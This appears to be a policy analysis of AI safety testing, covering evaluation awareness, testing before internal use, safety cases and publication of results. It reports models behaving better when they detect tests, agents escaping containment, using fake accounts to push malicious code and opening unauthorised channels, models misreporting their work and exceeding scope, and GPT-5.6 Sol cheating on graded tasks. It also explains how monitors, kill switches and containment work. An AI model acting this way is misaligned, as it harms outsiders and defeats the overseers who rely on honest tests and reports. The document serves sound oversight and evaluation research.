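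Test awareness can also make the worse of two models look better. Suppose two models behave well whenever they recognise a test. Model A misbehaves in 4% of real tasks and recognises 20% of tests, so testers see it misbehave in 3.2% of tests. Model B misbehaves in 8% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests, so testers see it misbehave in only 1.6%.

If testers knew what share of tests a model recognised, they could correct their results. But they usually have to estimate this by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. If a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, an observed misbehaviour rate of 1% implies a real rate of 2% when it recognises half of its tests, and 20% when it recognises 95%.

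### How awareness has grown since 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train models not to take "covert actions", meaning deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, which could account for some of the improvement.

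*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's chief executive (Hobbhahn, 2025), reported that November that evaluation awareness had reached 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, a rise from 2% to 20.6% would reduce its observed misbehaviour by about 19%. That is far too little to explain a thirtyfold fall in covert actions, unless the models recognised many tests without mentioning it.

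Hobbhahn also reported that models took more covert harmful actions when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested, and fewer when they added it. Anthropic had found a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed signs of recognising tests about 13% of the time. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. But it remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness accounted for only part of its improvement over them.

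By 2026, models mentioned being evaluated much more often in some tests. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In OpenAI's simulation of staff coding tasks, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. The difference between Apollo's figures and OpenAI's suggests that models recognise some kinds of test more easily than others.

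These rates may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol did, so when Astra doesn't mention a test, that is weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed one. The rates can also overstate the effect on behaviour, since a model may notice a test and then act as it would have anyway. OpenAI therefore separately counts "oversight gaming", in which a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it seems to lead it to undermine the test. OpenAI warns that even this measure doesn't prove what caused the model's behaviour.

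Apollo's results for Astra could understate its misbehaviour if the model recognised tests without saying so. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra recognised 50.6% of its runs as tests and behaved well in all of them, its rate in the rest would be about 0.34%, still far below Sol's. For that rate to reach 36%, Astra would have to have recognised 99.5% of the runs. That seems unlikely, but Apollo had only three days for its tests and could not rule out silent recognition. It concluded that the low rates did not provide substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

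### What testers can do about awareness

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a 2026 survey, discusses three main remedies. Testers can make their scenarios more like real use, developers can limit what models learn about evaluations during training, and researchers can suppress the awareness of being tested inside the model.

OpenAI tried to make testing more realistic by simulating staff coding tasks. It took real conversations, removed the final response and had the new model, Astra, write a replacement, while another language model simulated the tools. A third language model, acting as judge, tried to pick the real ending from each pair and chose Astra's 42.6% of the time. The figure would have been about 50% if the endings had been indistinguishable. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the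 original conversations, which came from several models.

Testers can also discard the runs in which a model mentions a test. When OpenAI did this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, almost the same as the 53% reduction in the full set. This makes it less likely that openly expressed test awareness explains Astra's better result. The check is inconclusive, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and the remaining runs may be ones in which the model had less temptation to misbehave.

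Evaluators can directly suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, even when the model doesn't mention that awareness. But this requires access to the model's internal activity, which few outside evaluators have. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends that governments standardise meaningful access for independent evaluators and make sure that models' reasoning stays readable to humans. Readable reasoning matters because most current measures of awareness depend on it.

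### Claude Opus 4.6: a test without a verdict

Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, partly because it lacked time. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the model also recognised tests so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* points to the passage about this in Anthropic's system card.

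Apollo was right not to present weak evidence as a finding, but its decision had no effect on the release. If the law required only that an outside evaluator test a model for alignment, a developer could arrange a short test, get no conclusion and still release the model legally. An unfavourable finding would then be least likely for the models best able to recognise tests.

Apollo had less than two weeks between receiving the first checkpoint and the launch, and it believed that further experiments might have been worthwhile, so the episode does not rule out using alignment tests to inform a release. A longer test might have produced a verdict, or shown that the available methods could not produce one.

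### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI also learned a lot about alignment from its hacking tests of July 2026, in which agents acted against real people and organisations. It ran 122 attempts with seven models, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those attempts, or about 8%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt.

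Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cited researchers who tied the 19 actions to "a few connected behaviors", so they were not 19 independent failures. In the most elaborate case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several fake accounts to praise the code and, according to Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet*, posted its comments a few minutes apart so that they would look like independent opinions. The technical report that Willison (2026) quoted described the attempts as unsuccessful and found no evidence of real-world harm.

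The agents had not broken an explicit rule against using the internet, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported that their instructions did not tell them to avoid social engineering. The challenge was also nearly impossible, which may have led them to try unusual methods. One could reasonably blame poor instructions, but a human security tester would not need a written warning against deceiving a stranger into running malicious code.

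It is also unclear whether the agents knew the people were real. Mythos 5 first considered that the whole internet might be a simulation. It later concluded that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably real and that its own actions there had real consequences, and it carried on. UK AISI said it was not yet certain when the agent understood this.

The 1% example assumes that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, but in a hacking exercise, a model might behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. If a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks and 30% of those it believes are simulated, and it takes half of a tester's scenarios for simulations, the tester will see misbehavior in 17.5% of them. Awareness of testing can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is, and a tester may not know which error is larger.

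These runs came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.6, which was already public. But UK AISI built its simulated supply-chain test in response to cases like these, and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before that model's release on 3 September. It took a few weeks to turn an unexpected failure into a new alignment test, faster than a legislature or standards body could have written one into a rule.

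### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

Alignment tests have stopped a release. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work.

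OpenAI paused the release because of tests of the model's behaviour, not because of an accident. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* noted that a different model had slipped past OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September. GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved in one way, as it was less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported Jain's explanation that it was hard to make an agent persistent enough to overcome obstacles while keeping it within its limits. A company could easily have marketed that persistence as progress, so OpenAI deserves credit for delaying the release over its side effects.

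This is the best evidence that alignment tests can decide a release, even with current methods. Evaluation awareness also gives less reason to doubt a bad result of this kind. If a model misleads testers even when it knows it is being tested, there is little reason to expect it to be more honest with customers. However, OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged the result. Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard if a competitor were about to launch.

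After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. It also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and tightened the containment of training and testing before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. These changes make misbehaviour easier to catch or limit, but they don't show whether OpenAI corrected the tendencies that had led it to shelve the earlier model.

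According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quoted, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.1 Astra had a similar fault. Because OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, readers can't tell from that comparison how much it improved on the model it replaced.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, so a similar score may mean worse behaviour in deployment. Suppose an old and a new model each misbehave in 3% of tests, and both behave well whenever they recognise a test. If the old model recognised 40% of its tests, it misbehaved in 5% of the rest. If the new model recognised 60%, it misbehaved in 7.5% of the rest. Mowshowitz made a similar argument, that similar scores indicate developers are losing ground. He may be right, but the size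 of the effect depends on how the model acts when it recognises a test, which OpenAI's awareness figures alone can't establish.

### What a rule could do with a bad or unclear result

Bad results are more informative than good ones, so a rule should treat them differently. Serious deception or disregard for limits in a realistic test could stop a release until the developer had explained the behaviour and dealt with it. A good result would remove that obstacle, but the developer would still need other evidence that the model was safe, such as records of how it had behaved in real work.

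Some bad results would be false alarms. A model might attack a target only because it had correctly worked out that the target was fake. The developer could repeat the test in a more convincing setting, or show from the model's internal activity that it behaves differently when it believes the consequences are real. This would delay some harmless models, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that such delays can be tolerable.

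Regulators need a separate rule for inconclusive results. Under the EU Code, companies that can't find an evaluator should allow for the added uncertainty. Regulators could apply the same principle when an evaluator tests a model but can't reach a conclusion. Anthropic would then have had to either explain why the remaining evidence was good enough to release Claude Opus 4.6 without Apollo's verdict, or give Apollo time to run the experiments it wanted.

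## Whether testing must come before internal use

A bad alignment result can stop a release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company's own staff may have been using the model for months by then. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (17 January 2025) that developers and evaluators, including METR itself, were focusing too much on tests before release.

### Why release may be too late

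Cars, toys and medical devices mostly endanger the people who use them, so it makes sense to test them before sale. METR accepted that the same approach would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption. But a powerful model can harm the public while its developer is still keeping it secret. METR compared this with work on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which requires strong security long before anyone uses the results.

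One such danger is theft, because a thief who copies a model's weights can use them even if the developer never meant to release the model. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by taking it offline, and can stop staff from misusing it by withdrawing their access. But as METR pointed out, the weights can still be stolen for as long as they exist, even if nobody uses them.

Harm can also begin inside the company. An employee could misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, or a few executives could secretly decide how to use an extremely powerful system. The model itself might pursue goals nobody gave it. METR gave the examples of an AI agent sabotaging research, copying its own weights to outside hardware, or persuading people to help it. Some of this could happen during training, before any employee has used the model for ordinary work.

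A model that helps build its successor can pass on its faults. Suppose an unreleased model writes code for a company's next training run and makes 50,000 changes in three months. Pre-release tests then show that it plants a hidden flaw in one of every 1,000 changes. Even if the company cancels the release, it still has about 50 flaws to find, and some may already have affected the next model.

Earlier testing would help more with some of these dangers than with others. It can show how much damage a stolen copy of the model could do, and therefore how much security the model needs, though it can't prevent the theft itself. It can also help a company decide which employees should have access. Testing is least reliable for a model with aims of its own, since such a model may recognise the test and behave well during it.

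METR considered tests before release probably necessary but not sufficient. At a minimum, it wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before "widespread internal usage". It also asked them to forecast what future models would be able to do, and to avoid building any that their protections could not handle.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case in which internal use went wrong. OpenAI gave some staff limited, monitored access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model then behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused its internal use.

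In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to do so. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cited it. The result was harmless, but a dangerous one would have spread just as easily.

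Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. A 30-minute test would have recorded no escape by the new model either, so testers with tests designed around the older models could easily have missed the difference.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because a series of steps can lead to a bad outcome even if each step looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity, which seems too lenient in at least one case. In that case, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine, and failed only because the command timed out.

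OpenAI concluded that tests can never fully match real use, so companies should begin with limited, monitored access and be ready to withdraw it. This is a good reason not to require every test to finish before any employee uses a model. But the company could contain these failures partly because few people had access, which is also a reason to test before widespread use.

Three other incidents began in testing or training. In July 2026, during an internal hacking evaluation, OpenAI's agents got past restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. They set up unauthorised channels to communicate with one another and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

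After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, Free Press Journal reported. Then, on 20 September, a model still in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access through a network misconfiguration. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

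A rule requiring tests before internal use would probably not have prevented any of these three incidents. The September model had not yet reached that stage, and in the other two cases the agents did the damage during tests.

### When a test harms outsiders

If a test environment has a gap, the model may target outsiders while pursuing its goal. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation, and the people UK AISI's agents targeted that same month had not agreed to take part in the institute's. Testing earlier would not protect such people, and could expose them to a model its developer knows even less about.

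Containment has to come before testing. But how strong the containment must be depends on how capable the model is, which a company learns by testing. A cautious company could begin with containment built for a stronger model than it expects, run the least dangerous tests first, and loosen the restrictions only when the results justify it.

OpenAI cuts off internet access during training. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their restrictions or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from, so that staff can find weaknesses before another model exploits them. These exercises carry some of the same risk as the tests they are meant to make safe, and OpenAI's guidelines call for a safety analysis before anyone uses checkpoints from a frontier training run for these exercises.

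Monitoring can limit the damage if containment fails. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described the time limits OpenAI set in August. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert was for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and OpenAI expected them to pause the activity if they couldn't. A model could therefore continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble, which is how long the model in the GitHub case took to escape.

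In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that cuts off a research job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. This makes cutting off access much faster, but a person or monitoring system still has to notice the problem and decide to act.

### Checks before employees use a model

By August 2026, OpenAI had accepted much of METR's premise. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

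OpenAI's written rules had covered those risks only in part. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal deployment only "in some cases", when a model might get around the company's oversight.

OpenAI's November 2026 rules require a safety review before internal use as well as before release. During research, when OpenAI is least certain of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once employees use the model for practical work, it can have access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems. Containment then protects much less, so the company depends more on the model's own behaviour. The review before internal use is therefore probably more important than the review before release for preventing harm by the model itself, although the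 public sees only the release.

The November rules leave some discretion about who checks the result. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review a decision to advance a model, and a board committee may oversee it. A company could reasonably let its senior committee skip some small experiments, but giving a model wide access to internal code for the first time seems important enough to require a review.

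Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment, as its August Risk Report describes, and has let an outsider look for weaknesses in the company itself. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, a specialist spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining that they were an "evil Claude". Wiblin explained in *Landmark new METR report*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the specialist had to work out how to get away with a rogue deployment. A rogue deployment is an AI running inside the company without the company's permission.

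An exercise of this kind tests the company's defences as well as the model. If the specialist finds a server that nobody monitors, the company can fix the problem before it has a model that could exploit it. The finding also remains useful when the model changes, as long as the server stays the same. But a person imagining that they are Claude may miss plans that Claude would think of and come up with others that it wouldn't, so the exercise can't replace tests of the model's own behaviour.

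### What a safety case is

OpenAI's newer rules also require safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where failures can be catastrophic.

A safety case is an argument that a set of test results is good enough for a particular decision. Suppose a company wants 200 engineers to use an unreleased model for coding for eight weeks. Its main claim might be that the risk is acceptable, supported by three narrower claims: that the model can reach only approved systems, that a monitor will catch attempts to go further, and that the model rarely makes such attempts. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as an attempt to break the containment, a trial of the monitor or an alignment test.

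Reviewers can then look for the weakest part of the argument. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of escape attempts and the containment fails to stop 5%. If the two fail independently, 5 in every 1,000 attempts will both succeed and go unnoticed. But if any attempt that defeats the containment also disables the monitor, the figure is 50 in every 1,000. The company could have measured both failure rates correctly and still underestimate the risk by a factor of ten. A good safety case would have to show that the two protections do not depend on the same machine or password.

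A safety case applies only in the context it describes. A company that later wanted to give the model internet access or let it train a successor would need to revise the case, even if the model had not changed. This makes safety cases well suited to internal use, which usually expands gradually. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts training and fine-tuning as development.

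On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer through alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI recommends that developers avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds at which such awareness blocks further progress, and keep unalterable records of agents' actions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

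OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers have long experience of how metal fails under stress, but nobody has comparable experience of how a model will behave after the next increase in its abilities. Some of the evidence in its safety case will therefore come from weaker models.

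Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November OpenAI required approved safety cases for research jobs in which models act as agents. How much protection this gives depends on who approves the cases and whether they ever reject one. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure that OpenAI's September proposals would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would put the company far ahead of existing practice.

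OpenAI then proposed a similar burden of proof for models that do not yet exist. On 30 November, it called for shared limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, and for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

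A company can measure perplexity early in training, before it gives a model any tools. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous with little change in its perplexity, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to combine the measure with other evaluations.

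### Objections to testing before internal use

Developers can object that an unreleased model changes too often to test properly. Suppose a 60-day training run produces a new checkpoint every day. If a full assessment takes two weeks, one team would need 120 weeks to assess all 60, and nearly every result would apply to a version the company had already replaced.

However, not every checkpoint needs such thorough testing. AISI has suggested testing at intervals, when there is reason to think the risk has increased. One trigger would be a model beating the previous best score on general benchmarks, during training or after release. Others would be significant changes to the system, such as new tools, and outside advances that let users get more from an existing model. A company could run quick benchmarks daily and reserve the slow tests for these occasions.

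Capability benchmarks would miss some faults. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, and a model could become more deceptive without scoring any higher on mathematics or coding. Developers would also need to run a short set of alignment tests at regular intervals and change them often enough that models did not learn to recognise them.

It is also hard to say when internal deployment begins. A researcher may ask a new checkpoint a few questions, then let it write code in a closed environment, and later give it to a small team. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that there are many types and degrees of deployment. OpenAI considers a model internally deployed once employees use it for practical work, but its description of the research stage also includes using models in contained environments. A model could do valuable work on its successor in such an environment and still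 be classed as "research". Similarly, a public release can avoid testing if the company calls it a minor update.

A rule could avoid some disputes over what counts as deployment by tying reviews to what a model is allowed to do. Live internet access, permission to change important code and a role in training another model could each require a review, whatever the company calls that stage of development. Companies would still argue about which code is important, but they can check a model's permissions more easily than they can agree on a definition of deployment.

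The most serious objection to bringing in outsiders this early is that they would learn a company's plans from its unfinished models, and staff would have to explain tools and training methods that may change within days. METR conceded that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, and that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection from theft. It therefore asked companies to publish how they decide whether to scale up and how they manage the risks of internal use, without sharing everything about their models. It also wanted much stronger protection for whistleblowers, who could report policy violations without an outsider having to inspect every checkpoint.

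Early checks can also delay safety research, because researchers need access to a new model to study its faults. When OpenAI tightened its rules in August, many jobs involving Astra had to wait until staff upgraded the environments the jobs ran in. Help Net Security reported that the company moved safety and alignment work first, which is a sensible way to limit the delay to research.

A company that stops to do this work may also fall behind its rivals. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and according to InfoCom, OpenAI had to make such choices without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. This problem is worse for internal use than for release, because competitors can see when a model goes on sale but usually can't see when its developer starts using it.

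### The dispute over keeping models in-house

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that their companies can safely release their most capable models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that staff and outside researchers were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that unreleased models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

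The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the models they described. But the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed make the concern about control credible.

Keeping a model in-house removes some dangers. Criminals can't sign up to use it, and a rare failure won't recur across millions of customers. Some people suggested that companies could share the benefits through products for science or business without giving the public the full model. But thieves could still steal the model, employees could misuse it, and it could act against its instructions or introduce faults into its successor. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarised the Axios report, included researchers' warnings that internal testing and use also carry risks.

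Such a policy could also reduce testing, because many existing duties, including the EU Code's full assessment, apply only at release. A developer that considered a model too dangerous to sell could therefore be required to do less outside testing than if it had released a safer one. It would also have a commercial reason to keep using the model internally, since a model that speeds up research is valuable even without customers.

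"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson also cited a delay to the pre-training of a recent model, which gave the company time for more security work. InfoCom reported that the delay lasted six weeks and that Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any security incident. Such a delay can reduce the risk of theft from the first day of training, before there is a finished model to test.

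## What must be published about the results

Outsiders learn only what the company or its evaluator publishes about a model's tests. Either can disclose that a test took place, what the result was, what method produced it, and why the result justified releasing the model.

A hospital deciding whether to use a model mainly needs to know that someone competent tested the version on sale, and what they found. Researchers need the method so they can repeat the test and find mistakes in it. Regulators need the company's reasoning for releasing the model, because that decision depends on how much risk the company was prepared to accept as well as on a score. Rival developers can learn from one another's methods, and may learn from a worrying result that their own next model could reach the same level.

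In its launch post for GPT-5.6, OpenAI described its "most extensive evaluation period yet", which combined human red-teaming with automated tests. Readers learn from this only that testing took place. In its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI also reported that its Safety Advisory Group had determined that neither model reached the High threshold in any category. To check this finding, readers would need to know what scores would have led the group to decide otherwise.

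OpenAI has promised to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category it tracks and "our reasoning for the deployment decision", but the promise doesn't mention methods. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests, quotes the promise.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is Google's name for a system card. The company had pledged at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major releases that went beyond the state of the art, and Fortune (2025) judged that this model almost certainly qualified.

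On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental", and that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model went into production. But days earlier, according to TIME, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. If the tests were complete, Google could have published a summary of the results on the day of release.

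The information came out in stages:

- On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a short card with a brief section on safety tests.
- On 28 April, after 34 days, it added a 17-page document on specific evaluations. Google had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers without naming them.
- In late June, it published a longer report.

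These stages roughly followed a policy stated in the first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). Google planned to publish one detailed technical report for each model family, after the family became generally available. Under that policy, people could use a model for months before researchers saw how Google had tested it.

Sixty British parliamentarians wrote to the head of Google DeepMind on 29 August, accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (PauseAI UK, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025). They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for safety reports, and name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

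Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also disclosed that UK AISI had received the model only after its release. Anyone who read only the first statement could easily have assumed that the institute had tested the model before release, which is a good reason to publish testing dates as well as testers' names.

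The Seoul text, in AGORA's copy, requires "public transparency" but sets no deadline, so it is hard to prove that Google broke its commitment by publishing late. The complaint about outside testers is stronger. Signatories agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments and others take part in assessing risk, so a company must say so even if nobody did. PauseAI drew a similar distinction, alleging that Google had broken the spirit of the commitment on testing and explicitly broken the one on outsiders' involvement. Google could reply that the text requires only a general explanation, not one for each model. In April, it had told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

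### OpenAI and xAI releases without a card

OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. It published no report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many benchmarks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). This is a fair reason for a shorter report, since a weaker model may add no new danger. But readers still needed the dangerous-capability scores, which would have fit on a page, to check that GPT-4.1 was weaker in the areas that mattered.

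xAI released Grok 4 that July with no system card at all, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). People then disagreed about whether the company had tested it. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quoted a researcher who wrote that Google and OpenAI at least did something to assess safety before deployment, and "xAI does not". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called it "false" that the company had done no dangerous capability evaluations. Outsiders had no published results with which to settle the matter.

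xAI later published its first model card and a risk management framework. It would accept a model for deployment if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The critic could make this objection only because xAI had published its standard, and a company might conclude that it is safer to publish nothing. Publication duties that apply to every large developer, such as those in California's law, reduce that advantage.

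### What developers published in 2026

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers malicious use and loss of control. It also gives methods and results for tests of weapons, hacking and manipulation. Three months later, the company, by then part of SpaceX, launched Grok 4.5 without a model card, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. Park's article appeared on a small trade site at about the time of the launch, so it is weak evidence, and the company may have published a card afterwards. If Park is right, publishing one card did not settle the company's practice.

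OpenAI published much more about GPT-6 Astra in September. Its system card included the number of runs behind several tests, unfavourable findings from UK AISI, and Apollo's view that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured proved little. The November card for GPT-6.2 Astra was less helpful on one important point, because it compared the model with GPT-6 Astra instead of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

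Anthropic divides the information between system cards and Risk Reports. It disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo had given no formal assessment, but the Risk Reports now contain its argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone who wants to know why Anthropic released a particular model may have to read both.

### METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A result can mislead readers who don't know how the testers scored it. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR used the success rates to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time.

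GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks. In some runs, it hid code in an intermediate submission that revealed the tests METR would use to grade the final answer. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three rules for handling these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
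|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves four without cheating, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the tester discards the four attempts that involved cheating. The time horizon would be below 16 hours under the first rule and above 16 hours under the other two.

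Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. As a result, the upper end of the interval is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work.

The other rules have faults too. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do tasks it might have solved honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Depending on the rule, a company could truthfully publish 11.3 hours, close to the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, or more than 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. METR added that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so readers also need those to compare figures from different evaluators.

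METR considered none of the three figures robust, but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Someone who read only the conclusion would probably assume it came from the time-horizon test.

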